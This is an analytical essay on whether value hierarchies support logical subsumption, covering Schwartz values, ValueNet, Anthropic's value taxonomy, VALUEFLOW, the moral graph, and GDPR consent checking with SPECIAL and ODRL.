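The links may also have been weak. The overall scores for steering by prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, but the published formula gives at least 1 if it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. If the scores exclude those correlations, the typical correlation between changes in two different values was only about 0.03 to 0.05.

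Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tested whether the hierarchy helps programs detect values in text. They used 74,231 sentences that annotators had labelled for the 19 values. They gave a sentence a group's label if it expressed any value in that group, so every value's label implied its group's label by definition. Hedonism, face and humility each belonged to two of the four main groups.

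Researchers compared models that predicted Schwartz's 19 values directly with systems that first predicted the group a value belongs to. If a system didn't detect a group, it could not report any value in it. Predicting the group first never reliably improved the results and sometimes made them significantly worse.

The subsumptions were true: a sentence that doesn't express self-transcendence can't express benevolence. But the program often missed a group that was present, and then used the subsumption to rule out values it would otherwise have found. Suppose a direct model finds 60 of 100 sentences about benevolence, and the group detector recognises self-transcendence in 80% of those 60. The combined system then finds only 48. Adding the group test can remove false alarms, but it can't recover any of the 40 sentences that the direct model missed.

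The experiments used models small enough for a single 8 GB graphics card, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes about the groups. Yeste and Rosso also suggest, but did not test, using the groups to adjust probabilities, so that doubt about self-transcendence would make benevolence less likely without ruling it out.

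## Three catalogues of values built for machines

Schwartz drew up his list of values to describe people, but researchers have also built catalogues of values for programs to use. The links in these catalogues mean very different things, and a program could safely treat very few of them as subsumptions. In ValueNet, an ontology of moral values, a link connects a value to a role within it, such as the victim in harm. In a taxonomy built by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a link connects a value to a cluster of similar ones. In the "moral graph", a link connects a value to another that people judged wiser.

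### Moral foundations as sets of roles

ValueNet draws on moral foundations theory, in which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues trace human morality to several evolved motivational systems that each culture elaborates in its own way. The theory pairs each value with its violation:

- care and harm
- fairness and cheating
- loyalty and betrayal
- authority and subversion
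- sanctity and degradation
- liberty and oppression

ValueNet represents each value and each violation as a "description", a set of roles. A "situation" is a set of facts, such as those stated in a sentence. A situation satisfies a description when it contains something to fill each role.

One description can subsume another, although the link between harm and victim is not a subsumption, since a victim isn't a kind of harm. *Sandra* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that reasons over such descriptions. In one of its examples, a commercial transaction needs an agent and an item, while a purchase needs a consumer, a business and an item. Consumers are agents, so whatever satisfies the description of a purchase also satisfies that of a commercial transaction.

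The direction of subsumption is easy to get wrong. A description with more roles is a larger set of roles but a narrower concept, because fewer situations satisfy it. Lazzari and colleagues use ⊆ to state that satisfaction passes from one description to another. Their statement is true if ⊆ means "is narrower than" but false if it means "has a subset of the roles of".

Sentences rarely mention everything in a long description, so Sandra also calculates the share of roles that a situation fills. These partial scores don't preserve subsumption. Suppose Harm has two roles, perpetrator and victim, and HarmAtNight adds a third, time. Any situation that fully satisfies HarmAtNight also satisfies Harm. But "the shop opens at nine" fills only the time role, so it scores 1/3 for HarmAtNight and 0 for Harm.

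Filling the roles also doesn't determine what happened. A situation with Bob, a company and a laptop may be a purchase or a prize, and Sandra allows both interpretations. A conventional reasoner that classified the situation both ways would report a contradiction if its axioms made purchases and prizes mutually exclusive. Allowing both is useful for listing possible interpretations, but less useful for checking whether someone kept a promise. The firm, the broker and the customer data are all present whether the firm sells the data or refuses to. If a description of privacy had only those three roles, the firm would satisfy it in both cases.

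### Detecting values in 6,844 sentences

Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Moral Values*, tested how well ValueNet's roles identify values. They used ten of the twelve descriptions, leaving out betrayal and liberty, and asked a small language model, Mistral-7B, to write 1,000 sentences for each. Without mentioning values, each prompt gave three example sentences that expressed one value, with their roles marked, and asked for a new sentence containing 2 to 15 randomly chosen roles.

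Of the 10,000 sentences, 1,166 contained roles the model had made up. The researchers' software could correctly read about 77% of the rest, which left 6,844.

Only 30% of these sentences predominantly satisfied the description of the intended value. Guessing among ten values would be right about 10% of the time. Lazzari and colleagues explain that the values share many roles, so a sentence with an agent, an action and a time partly fits several descriptions.

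This is plausible, but their figures don't quite support it. They report 513 unique roles across ten descriptions, with an average of 51 per description. That average gives only about 510 roles in total, so if all 513 were different, the values could share almost none. The 513 probably counts shared roles more than once.

The prompts may also be part of the problem. They included roles from the whole ontology, so a sentence modelled on examples of care might have had to include roles typical of cheating. Nobody checked by hand whether the sentences expressed the intended values, although their emotional tone was broadly as expected, with sentences about fairness and loyalty more positive than those about oppression and cheating.

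Sentences that scored highly for care also tended to score highly for degradation and subversion. The researchers suggest that the three descriptions share roles, or that people often express degradation and subversion as a lack of care. A program that treated this correlation as subsumption would classify caring for someone as a way of degrading them.

The researchers then trained classifiers on two thirds of the sentences to recover the intended value, and tested them on the rest. The most accurate was LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Its input could be the ValueNet scores, the words in the sentence, or the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

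| Information available to LightGBM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ValueNet scores | 50% |
| Words | 45% |
| Words and ValueNet scores | 62% |
| Embedding | 42% |
| Embedding and ValueNet scores | 57% |

The ValueNet scores clearly helped, but often not by matching a sentence to the right description. In a simpler classifier that the researchers could inspect, authority was the only value whose own description was among the ten most useful clues for identifying it. A high score for care was the best clue that a sentence was about subversion.

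Other clues were quirks of the generated text. The name "John" counted towards several values, and "dimly" and "lit" were among the strongest clues for loyalty. Some of the 62% may therefore reflect Mistral's writing habits, and the result might not hold for sentences that people wrote.

Lazzari and colleagues conclude that ValueNet needs finer definitions. More distinctive roles would probably help, but the online version of their system also cannot label a sentence as unrelated to morality, because almost every sentence has an agent or some other general role.

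### Sorting 3,307 values into clusters

For *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic's researchers started from conversations instead of a theory. They sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A language model then named the values Claude displayed in each, using at most four words per value.

The study counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to guide a response. The taxonomy therefore includes "dominance" and "amorality" as well as "helpfulness", so a program can't infer that something is good because it's in the taxonomy.

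The researchers built the taxonomy from the bottom up:

1. A program converts each value into an embedding, so that values with similar meanings are close together.
2. A method called k-means groups the values. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each value to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its values, and repeats.
3. A language model proposes broader categories for each group, taking nearby groups into account, and removes duplicates.
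4. The procedure assigns each value to the single category that suits it best.
5. The procedure renames each category to fit what it now contains.

Repeating this produced 266 categories, then 26, then five. The researchers reviewed every category and rewrote unclear names. They had asked for five categories at the top level, so the data do not show that Claude's values naturally fall into five kinds.

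| Top category | Share of all value expressions |
|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | 22.2% |
| Social | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

The shares add up to 100% because each value has only one parent at each level. This is convenient for statistics, but it limits what the taxonomy can represent. All 3,307 values are on the bottom level, so none of them can be above another. "Accuracy" and "historical accuracy" are both on the list, but the tree has no link showing that the second is a kind of the first.

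Human reviewers agreed with the values the model extracted in 98.8% of the cases they checked. They judged whether the values matched the conversations, so this figure is not evidence that the links between values are correct.

### Similarity and subsumption

Words can have similar embeddings for many reasons. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, point out that the words may be opposites, like "hot" and "cold", or name a whole and its part, like "car" and "wheel". On one of their measures, "vehicle" has a similarity of 0.82 to "headlight" but only 0.59 to "hot-air balloon". A threshold low enough to count hot-air balloons as vehicles would also count headlights.

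K-means doesn't even use a threshold. It puts every value in some group, however far the value is from the centre.

The later steps should correct some of these mistakes, since a language model that proposes categories can draw on more than distance. But similarity also affects language models' judgements. Rodriguez and colleagues asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", where "daxable" is a made-up word. The models should answer yes only if the second thing is a kind of the first. They answered correctly in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, but they were more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar.

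People also rely on similarity. In a 1998 study by Steven Sloman, participants were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Rodriguez and colleagues tested small models, with two to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may rely less on similarity.

Anthropic's researchers use autonomy to illustrate how values vary with context. They distinguish four kinds:

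- Personal autonomy is a fundamental right of individuals.
- Team autonomy concerns performance at work.
- Patient autonomy operates within the ethical limits of healthcare.
- Learner autonomy concerns a student's development.

The shared word "autonomy" probably brings the embeddings of personal, patient, team and learner autonomy fairly close together, but the logical relations between these values differ. Patient autonomy is plausibly a kind of personal autonomy, since a patient who refuses an operation is exercising a right over their own life. Team autonomy isn't, because a team that may set its own hours can vote to start at seven in the morning even if one member wants to start later. Learner autonomy can conflict with personal autonomy, as when a tutor withholds an answer that the student has asked for.

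A tree that gives each value only one parent loses some of this wherever it puts the four values. If they all go under "autonomy", they become siblings, and the link from patient autonomy to personal autonomy disappears. If patient autonomy goes under medical care, a program searching for everything under "autonomy" will miss it.

### Letting a value have two parents

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring and steering the values that language models express. Its hierarchies come from existing theories, including Schwartz's and moral foundations theory. Schwartz's hedonism, humility and face each have two parents, and the framework keeps both. A hierarchy that allows two parents could place patient autonomy under both autonomy and medical ethics.

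Their training data usually record only one parent for a value that has two. Seven language models label each text by voting on the best category at each level, and the winning categories form a path from the top of the hierarchy. A text about saving face is therefore usually labelled "face" under either self-enhancement or conservation, but not both, although human annotators could choose several categories in disputed cases.

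The researchers then train an embedding model to place texts close together when their paths match from the top down and the texts both support or both oppose the value. As the formula is written, two texts that reach "face" by different routes don't match at any level, so training pushes them apart.

Anthropic's taxonomy derives its hierarchy from similarity between values, whereas here the hierarchy determines which texts the embeddings should place close together. The resulting embeddings followed the hierarchy much better than those of two existing models. But closeness still doesn't show that one thing is a kind of another. When the researchers score the embeddings, they expect a text that supports caring to be closer to one that opposes caring than to one about dependability. This is reasonable for grouping texts by topic, but a program that treated closeness as membership would count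 refusing to help an old lady as a form of caring.

Some links in the hierarchies are doubtful too. Rebellion falls under liberty, for example, but a rebel may want to install a dictator.

Kim and colleagues also compared steering a value directly with steering it through two related values. They instructed models to support or reject a value, then scored the responses from −10 (strongly opposed to the target value) to 10 (strongly in favour).

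| Target value | Values used instead | Told to support: directly / through the others | Told to reject: directly / through the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | 6.5 / 6.7 | −3.3 / −3.7 |
| Conformity | Following rules, not upsetting people | 7.1 / 7.5 | 4.7 / −1.7 |
| Face | Power, security | 7.6 / 7.6 | 5.1 / 3.9 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 6.7 / 5.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 |

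The two methods gave similar results when the models were told to support a value, whether or not the substitutes were kinds of the target, so the similarity is not evidence of subsumption. For example, caring is a kind of benevolence, but security isn't a kind of face, because a burglar alarm makes people safer without improving their reputation.

If conformity consists of following rules and not upsetting people, then telling a model to reject both should have the same effect as telling it to reject conformity. Yet the scores for the two instructions differ by 6.4 points, and models told directly to reject conformity still produced responses that favoured it. Knowing that one value subsumes another therefore doesn't tell us how a model will respond to an instruction about either.

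### The moral graph

The links in the moral graph are judgements about which of two values is wiser. In Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a chatbot interviewed 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation, about how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question. They could choose a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

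The chatbot turned each person's answers into a "values card" listing what that person pays attention to when making such choices. The cards are much more specific than ordinary value words. The paper shows how "honesty" could become at least three different cards: acknowledging the limits of the evidence, speaking so that others won't misunderstand, and saying what feels true to oneself even when it is hard.

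The researchers merged two cards only if people following either would attend to exactly the same things. The cards also had to be about equally detailed, so the researchers could not merge a specific card into a general one. After merging, 85 values remained.

A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if they no longer need the second once they have learned to choose by the first. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with something else. To collect these judgements, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in the story had become wiser. They added a link between the two values if a majority agreed, which produced 100 links.

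For example, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline when motivation is the problem. Neither value subsumes the other, because someone can be curious without being disciplined, and vice versa. Participants did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph leaves some pairs unranked, as a betterness order can.

A link also applies only in its own context and may fail in a narrower one. For example, curiosity may be the wiser value when a student lacks motivation, but perhaps not when the student also has an exam the next day.

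The stories could have influenced the answers. In the story about discipline, the narrator is exhausted and uninspired until a conversation about astronomy makes their eyes light up. A story about an enthusiast who never finished anything might have persuaded some of the same people that discipline was wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may affect the results and suggest using participants' own stories in future.

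### What transitive votes assume

To find the wisest value in each context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by the links between them. In its standard form, the score of a value *v* is

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

Here *N* is the number of values, and the sum covers every value *u* with a link to *v*, meaning people judged *v* wiser than *u*. *L*(*u*) is the number of values that people judged wiser than *u*, and *d* is a constant, often 0.85. Only the ratios between scores affect the ranking, so we can start every value with one point. Each value then passes on 85% of its total, split equally among the values that people judged wiser than it.

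Suppose that parents make five judgements about motivating children, with arrows pointing to the wiser value:

```
  obedience  →  discipline  →  curiosity  →  play
    1.00           1.85           2.57        3.19

  bribes  →  praise  ←  threats
   1.00       2.70       1.00
```

Parents judged praise wiser than discipline and obedience, and play wiser than praise. Play wins despite having only one direct judgment in its favor to praise's two, because it also gets credit for being wiser than discipline and obedience, although nobody compared it with either. Klingefjord and colleagues call these inherited judgments "transitive votes" and compare them to asking everyone for the best candidate they know, then following the chain of referrals.

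Treating votes as transitive makes sense only if "wiser than" is transitive, and the definition doesn't guarantee that, because making something unnecessary isn't a transitive relation. Owning a car can make a bus pass unnecessary, and moving to the city centre can make the car unnecessary, but then the bus pass may be useful again. Similarly, a parent who relies on curiosity may not need discipline, but may need it again after replacing curiosity with something else.

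Even if each person's judgements are transitive, those of the majority may not be. Suppose that three parents rank discipline, curiosity and family life from least to most wise:

- Ana: discipline, curiosity, family life
- Ben: curiosity, family life, discipline
- Cleo: family life, discipline, curiosity

Ana and Cleo think curiosity is wiser than discipline, Ana and Ben think family life is wiser than curiosity, and Ben and Cleo think discipline is wiser than family life, so the majority judgments form a cycle. The study found only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its links when they combined the results. Finding only one is reassuring, although a graph with only 100 links among 85 values provides few opportunities for cycles.

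PageRank also splits the credit a value passes on among the values judged wiser than it. If participants judge both curiosity and family life wiser than discipline, each gets half of what discipline passes on, even though neither judgement is evidence against the other. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) proves that PageRank is the only measure of its kind that satisfies a particular set of axioms. Ranking values with PageRank therefore means accepting all of those axioms, whether or not they suit judgements of wisdom.

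Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity, and say that it seems to hold for at least one step. They showed participants their own value beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. But thinking a position fair is weaker than agreeing that the first neighbour is wiser, and the question didn't test longer chains.

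They also found that "informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the method brings out expertise. However, this is only one value, and it came up in about 13 of 60 conversations (22%).

A link in the moral graph gives people a reason to replace one value with another. This may be what someone reconsidering their values needs, but it doesn't show whether a promise has been kept. If most people came to think encrypting data wiser than refusing to sell it, the firm might have good reason to make a different promise to its next customers, but selling its existing customers' data would still break its promise to them.

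## Checking consent to data use by subsumption

A program can use subsumption to check whether a company has kept to what its customers agreed, provided it compares the company's conduct with the agreement rather than with the value behind it. SPECIAL, an EU-funded research project, built software that does this for personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, consent is one of six grounds for processing such data. The logic of SPECIAL's check is sound, but its answers also depend on how a company words its purposes for using the data, and European law on purposes does not work by subsumption alone.

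### Consent as a class

Bonatti and colleagues represent a customer's consent as the class of all operations the customer permits, and a company's policy as the class of all operations the company may carry out under that policy. The policy complies with the consent exactly when the policy's class is a subclass of the consent's class. This follows the permission row of the direction table, since permission for something general covers the specific ways of doing it.

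Each policy has five attributes. In the project's main example, an imaginary company called BeFit sells a fitness tracker and asks for consent to run analytics on customers' biometric data, so that it can send them fitness recommendations. BeFit then wants to average a customer's heart rate:

| Attribute | Customer's consent | BeFit's operation | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fitness recommendations | Fitness recommendations | Same class |
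| Data | Biometric data | Heart rate | HeartRate ⊑ BiometricData |
| Processing | Analytics | Computing an average | ComputeAvg ⊑ Analytics |
| Recipient | BeFit | BeFit | Same class |
| Storage | In the EU | In the EU | Same class |

All five attributes of the operation fit the consent, so the operation complies. The consent is an intersection of five classes, so a mismatch on any one attribute would make the check fail.

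BeFit also asks to share customers' location data with their friends for social networking, and to store it in the EU for between one and five years. A customer who accepts both requests consents to the union of two classes, which doesn't let BeFit mix attributes from the two. Sending a customer's heart rate to her friends would combine the data from the first request with the purpose and recipients from the second, so neither class covers it.

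The test applies the storage period literally. The program represents one to five years as an interval from 365 to 1,825 days. Keeping the data for two years falls inside that interval, but deleting the data after six months doesn't, so a policy of early deletion would fail the check even though few customers would object to it. A consent with only an upper limit would avoid the problem, and Kirrane, Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *The SPECIAL-K Personal Data Processing Transparency and Compliance Platform*, point out that the GDPR's limits on storage call for upper bounds.

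An omission in the customer's consent favours the company, but an omission in the company's own policy counts against it. The consent to analytics mentions no storage period, so any period complies with it. If BeFit's policy omits the storage location, the program can't conclude that the data will stay in the EU, and the check fails.

### Reversing the check

Suppose the customer consents only to BeFit averaging her heart rate, while BeFit's policy allows any analytics on biometric data. The other three attributes stay the same. The policy would now comply only if BiometricData ⊑ HeartRate and Analytics ⊑ ComputeAvg, and neither follows from the vocabulary. For example, estimating stress from skin temperature is an analysis of biometric data, but it doesn't use heart rate or compute an average. BeFit's policy allows this operation but the customer hasn't consented to it, so the check fails.

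A failed check shows in advance that BeFit's policy allows operations that the customer hasn't permitted. It doesn't prove that BeFit has done anything wrong. SPECIAL also records operations in a log, so that an auditor can compare them with the consent afterwards. If BeFit only ever averaged heart rates, every operation in its log would pass.

The firm that sold encrypted customer data would fail the same test unless its customers had consented to sales, because EncryptedSale would not be a subclass of what they had permitted. SPECIAL puts the customer's own terms at the top instead of a general value such as privacy, so a company cannot substitute another use that serves the same value. For example, consent to averaging heart rates does not cover finding the highest one, although both are analytics.

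However, the program only compares descriptions, so if the firm recorded its sale as "analytics", the program would accept the label. Bonatti and colleagues therefore say that a company's formal policies must accurately represent its real processes.

Some consent checkers apply a weaker test. Robol, Breaux and colleagues (2022), in *Consent verification monitoring*, describe a system that reports whether an operation overlaps with a consent. They warn that a positive answer guarantees only that the consent covers part of the operation. The reversed BeFit query would therefore get a positive answer, because averaging a heart rate is one way of analysing biometric data. Users can avoid such misleading answers by making every query as specific as possible, but a company in a hurry has no incentive to do that.

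### Speed and the vocabulary

Companies may need to run these checks very often. Bonatti and colleagues give the example of a telecoms provider whose base stations produce about 15,000 location events per second. The provider can't store locations even briefly without a legal ground, so it can't postpone the checks.

Their program, PLR, works in two stages. It first puts the company's policies into a standard form and adds everything that the vocabulary implies about them. It can do this in advance, because the company knows its own policies. It then compares each policy with a customer's consent, attribute by attribute. The researchers generated test policies modelled on two of the project's pilots, and compared PLR with HermiT, a general-purpose reasoner:

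| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies | 120 | 100 |
| Consent policies | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Checks | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| PLR, time per check | 150 microseconds | 190 microseconds |
| HermiT, time per check | 3.67 milliseconds | 3.96 milliseconds |

PLR was more than 20 times faster, although its times leave out the first stage. Omitting that stage seems reasonable for a company that checks the same policies against thousands of customers. At about 6,000 checks per second, PLR could handle 40% of the base-station events. The checks are independent, so the provider could divide them among several machines.

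The evaluation measured only time, so it doesn't show that the vocabulary is right. The vocabulary contained 186 inclusions in a hierarchy four levels deep, and PLR would have run just as fast if somebody had placed heart rate under location data. Lawyers helped to design the policy language, which is some reassurance, but the evaluation didn't test whether lawyers or customers would agree with the answers.

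Even when a vocabulary is correct, changing it can alter what people have consented to. In an example from Robol and colleagues, customers consent to the collection of "location" when the company can locate them only through the mobile network. The company later adds Bluetooth beacons, which could reveal where in a shop somebody is standing. Placing BluetoothLocation under Location (BluetoothLocation ⊑ Location) seems harmless as a definition, but it would immediately extend the old consent to the beacons without anyone asking the customers. Robol and colleagues instead equate the old term with CellularLocation and create a new, broader term above both kinds of location.

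Customers can also withdraw consent, which is awkward in a monotonic logic because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. Robol and colleagues handle this by making time part of the consent. The class of moments from Tuesday onwards is a subclass of the class of moments from Monday onwards, so "from Monday but not from Tuesday" covers only Monday. Withdrawing consent closes the interval and leaves the history intact, but checking slows as the history grows. In a simulation of one customer, a query took 2.7 seconds after 90 days and 6.7 seconds after a year.

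Their system also allows a form of withdrawal that lets the company keep using data it has already collected, which they believe the GDPR permits. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is stricter in its 2020 guidelines on consent. Processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the company must then stop processing the data unless it has another legal ground. A program that correctly applies the more permissive rule could therefore allow processing that the guidelines prohibit.

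### Why "marketing" is usually too general

Kirrane and colleagues illustrate the benefits of SPECIAL's log with the story of Sue, who buys a BeFit tracker. She agrees that BeFit may build a profile of her activity and share it with other companies for marketing. Two years later, when she no longer uses the tracker, a local gym starts sending her emails. She checks the log and finds that BeFit gave the gym a profile showing that she hadn't been exercising lately, and that her consent allowed this. She can then withdraw her consent and ask both companies to delete her data.

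The log clearly helps Sue, but consent to a single broad purpose can permit a lot. Marketing is one of 31 purposes in the project's initial vocabulary, and consent to it covers every purpose below it. For the example, Kirrane and colleagues add "recommendation" as a kind of marketing, but advice to see a doctor about an irregular pulse is arguably a recommendation without being marketing.

European regulators had objected to such purposes years earlier. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) came from the advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Purpose limitation has two parts:

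- An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes.
- It must not then process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

To count as specified, a purpose must be detailed enough to show which processing it includes and which it excludes. According to the opinion, "marketing purposes", "improving users' experience" and "future research" will usually fail this test without more detail. A company may group related operations under an overall purpose, but it should not use one broad purpose to justify processing that is only remotely related to the original purpose.

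A subclass test can't detect this problem, because broader consent lets more operations pass. SPECIAL's language even includes the class AnyPurpose, which subsumes every purpose a company might have. A company that only wanted to pass the check should always ask for consent to AnyPurpose. Robol and colleagues build their system on the assumption that organisations ask for consent in vague terms, and observe that organisations do this to gain flexibility.

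Banning consent to anything in the top two levels of the hierarchy would not reliably solve the problem, because the number of levels above a purpose depends on how finely somebody has divided the vocabulary. The Article 29 Working Party says that the necessary detail depends on the context and the data. Simple language may be enough in clear cases, and extra detail can make things worse if it consists of legal disclaimers that customers won't understand.

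Sue's case is debatable by this standard. BeFit's request gave fitness advertisements with discounts for BeFit users as an example of marketing, so she could have expected to hear from a gym, but she might not have expected BeFit to tell the gym that she had stopped exercising.

The opinion interprets a 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the requirement of specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. The Board's 2020 guidelines on consent also quote the passage about vague purposes, so the objection to "marketing purposes" still applies under the GDPR.

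### Formal and substantive assessment

The Working Party distinguishes two ways to decide whether a later use of data is compatible with the original purpose. A formal assessment checks whether the purposes the company stated, usually in writing, cover the later use. A substantive assessment also considers how people understand those purposes, or should understand them, given the context.

Although the formal method can look more objective, the Working Party warns that it may encourage companies to state their purposes in increasingly legalistic terms, which leave room for further processing instead of protecting people. SPECIAL's subclass test is a formal assessment, so it would give companies the same incentive.

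The opinion's own example is a retailer that delivers a box of organic vegetables every week. Suppose that a program applied the subclass test to the retailer's stated purposes. The last two columns show the results if the retailer had stated only "handling orders", or had added "marketing":

| Later use of the data | Working Party's view | Handling orders | Handling orders and marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
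| Delivering the weekly box | Clearly compatible | Pass | Pass |
| Emailing the customer offers on the retailer's dairy products | Needs analysis | Fail | Pass |
| Giving the customer's details to a new organic butcher | Needs analysis | Fail | Pass, if the terms allow other recipients |
| Secretly giving Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users | Clearly incompatible | Fail | Pass, if the vocabulary counts personalised pricing as marketing |

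The program rejects two uses that the law might allow if the purpose is worded narrowly, but it could accept all four uses, including the secret discounts, if the purpose is worded broadly. Neither wording reproduces the middle category, in which somebody has to look at the circumstances.

A substantive assessment also has drawbacks. It is slower and less predictable, and the Working Party acknowledges that EU countries had interpreted purpose limitation differently. Customers may also prefer definite terms they can hold a company to. If regulators looked only at whether a new use served customers' interests, the firm that sold encrypted data might argue that its customers had no grounds for complaint. The Working Party's approach leaves less room for this argument because the assessment includes promises the company made when it collected the data, which can give customers reason to expect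 stricter limits on later uses.

### Compatible uses that are not subsumed

Article 6(4) of the GDPR now lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible, for cases where neither consent nor a specific law covers it. van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, summarise them:

- the relationship between the original purpose and the new one
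- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the type of data, such as whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as replacing names with codes

The article also mentions encryption as a safeguard, so encrypting customer data can help a company show that a new use is compatible. But encryption is only one consideration, and it doesn't change what the customers agreed to.

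The Court of Justice of the EU applied these factors in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server fault, Digi had copied customers' data into a test database. The court held that the copying could be compatible with the original purpose of providing subscriptions if the two were closely enough linked, and that Digi should not have kept the copy for longer than the tests required. Testing a database isn't a subclass of providing subscriptions, so a subclass check would have rejected the copy from the start.

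Robol and colleagues nevertheless define compatibility by subsumption. They interpret the GDPR as allowing a new purpose that is "comparable" to the original, and count it as comparable only if the original purpose subsumes it. This is too narrow an account of Article 6(4), since it would exclude the test database and leaves out the other factors. The subsumption rule suits consent better, because the Board's guidelines say that a company relying on consent needs additional consent for another purpose, unless a different legal ground fits. But if the original purpose is "advertising", the subsumption rule is too broad, because it authorises every kind of advertising.

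van Binsbergen and colleagues keep the two relations apart. In their system, "more specific than" is transitive, so the program can work out some of its instances. "Compatible with" is not transitive, and an expert has to enter each compatible pair. They made this choice mainly to ensure that somebody makes the judgement, but there is a good reason not to chain compatible purposes. Delivering vegetables may be compatible with advertising the retailer's own cheese, which may be compatible with advertising a partner's cheese, which may be compatible with helping the partner study its customers. Each step is short, yet the last purpose is a long way from delivering vegetables.

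Two other features of their system address weaknesses of the subclass test. First, the program authorises nothing under a purpose until an expert has certified that the purpose is specific enough, so BeFit could no longer rely on "marketing" just because the word was in the vocabulary. Second, experts record which purposes are compatible rather than which are incompatible, so a forgotten assessment does not count as approval. The company still makes these judgements about its own purposes, although a privacy authority can dispute them.

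SPECIAL has a second check that also depends on human judgement. It compares a company's policy with a partial encoding of the GDPR, which treats a compatible purpose and a legal ground, such as consent, as separate conditions. Bonatti and colleagues show that a policy of collecting data on people's religion with ordinary consent fails, because sensitive data requires a ground from a stricter list. The same policy for location data passes. The program is good at finding such mismatches, but an expert chooses the legal ground. If the company replaced "consent" with the stricter list's version of consent, the policy on religion would pass that condition, even if nobody had properly asked the customers.

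### Research and the proposed change to the GDPR

The GDPR already treats research differently from other new purposes. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research, with appropriate safeguards, shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. The European Commission proposed changing this in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, sets out the proposed wording, under which such research would "be considered to be compatible", regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4).

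The change is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the institutions could negotiate a final text. On 17 November, a headline on the German news site netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR changes as planned.

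If every use is either compatible or incompatible, replacing "not incompatible" with "compatible" makes no logical difference. The reference to Article 6(4) matters more. In 2013 the Working Party rejected the view that similar wording in the old directive was a general exception for research. It thought the safeguards and the likely effect on people still mattered. The proposal would come closer to an axiom, ResearchWithSafeguards ⊑ Compatible, which would hold whatever the original purpose.

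With such an axiom, a formal assessment would replace a substantive one, so much would depend on what counts as research. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal also widens the definition of scientific research and blurs the line between research in the public interest and commercial use of data, including AI development. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February says that research should take place in industry as well as universities. That is reasonable in itself, since companies do real science, but a company that persuaded a regulator to classify its product development as research would no longer have to show that its customers could have expected their data to be used for it.

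## Comparing data licences that use different vocabularies

The consent checker works because the company and its customers share one vocabulary. When a library and an archive negotiate over data, each may have its own terms for places, purposes and languages. A program has to relate those terms before it can compare what one side offers with what the other wants. A method published in February 2026 does this for policies written in ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language. Its guarantees assume that everything in the vocabulary is correct, though the vocabulary may be incomplete. That assumption is reasonable for countries but much less so for values.

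### Constraints that need outside knowledge

ODRL is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can read. Many European data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under agreed policies, have adopted it. A permission can carry constraints, and W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) gives each constraint three parts:

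- a left operand, such as purpose, place or number of uses
- an operator, such as "equals" or "less than"
- a right operand, which is the value to compare with

If a permission has several constraints, a use must satisfy all of them.

A program can check "number of uses, less than, 10" by counting, but "purpose, isA, non-commercial" and "place, isPartOf, Europe" are harder to check. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) defines "isA" as being an instance of the value and "isPartOf" as being contained by it, but a program can't work out from these definitions whether research is non-commercial or whether France is in Europe. Somebody has to supply a knowledge base, and the standard doesn't explain how to reason over one. *ODRL Open Issues*, by Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino, lists guidance on linking knowledge bases as a requirement for the next version.

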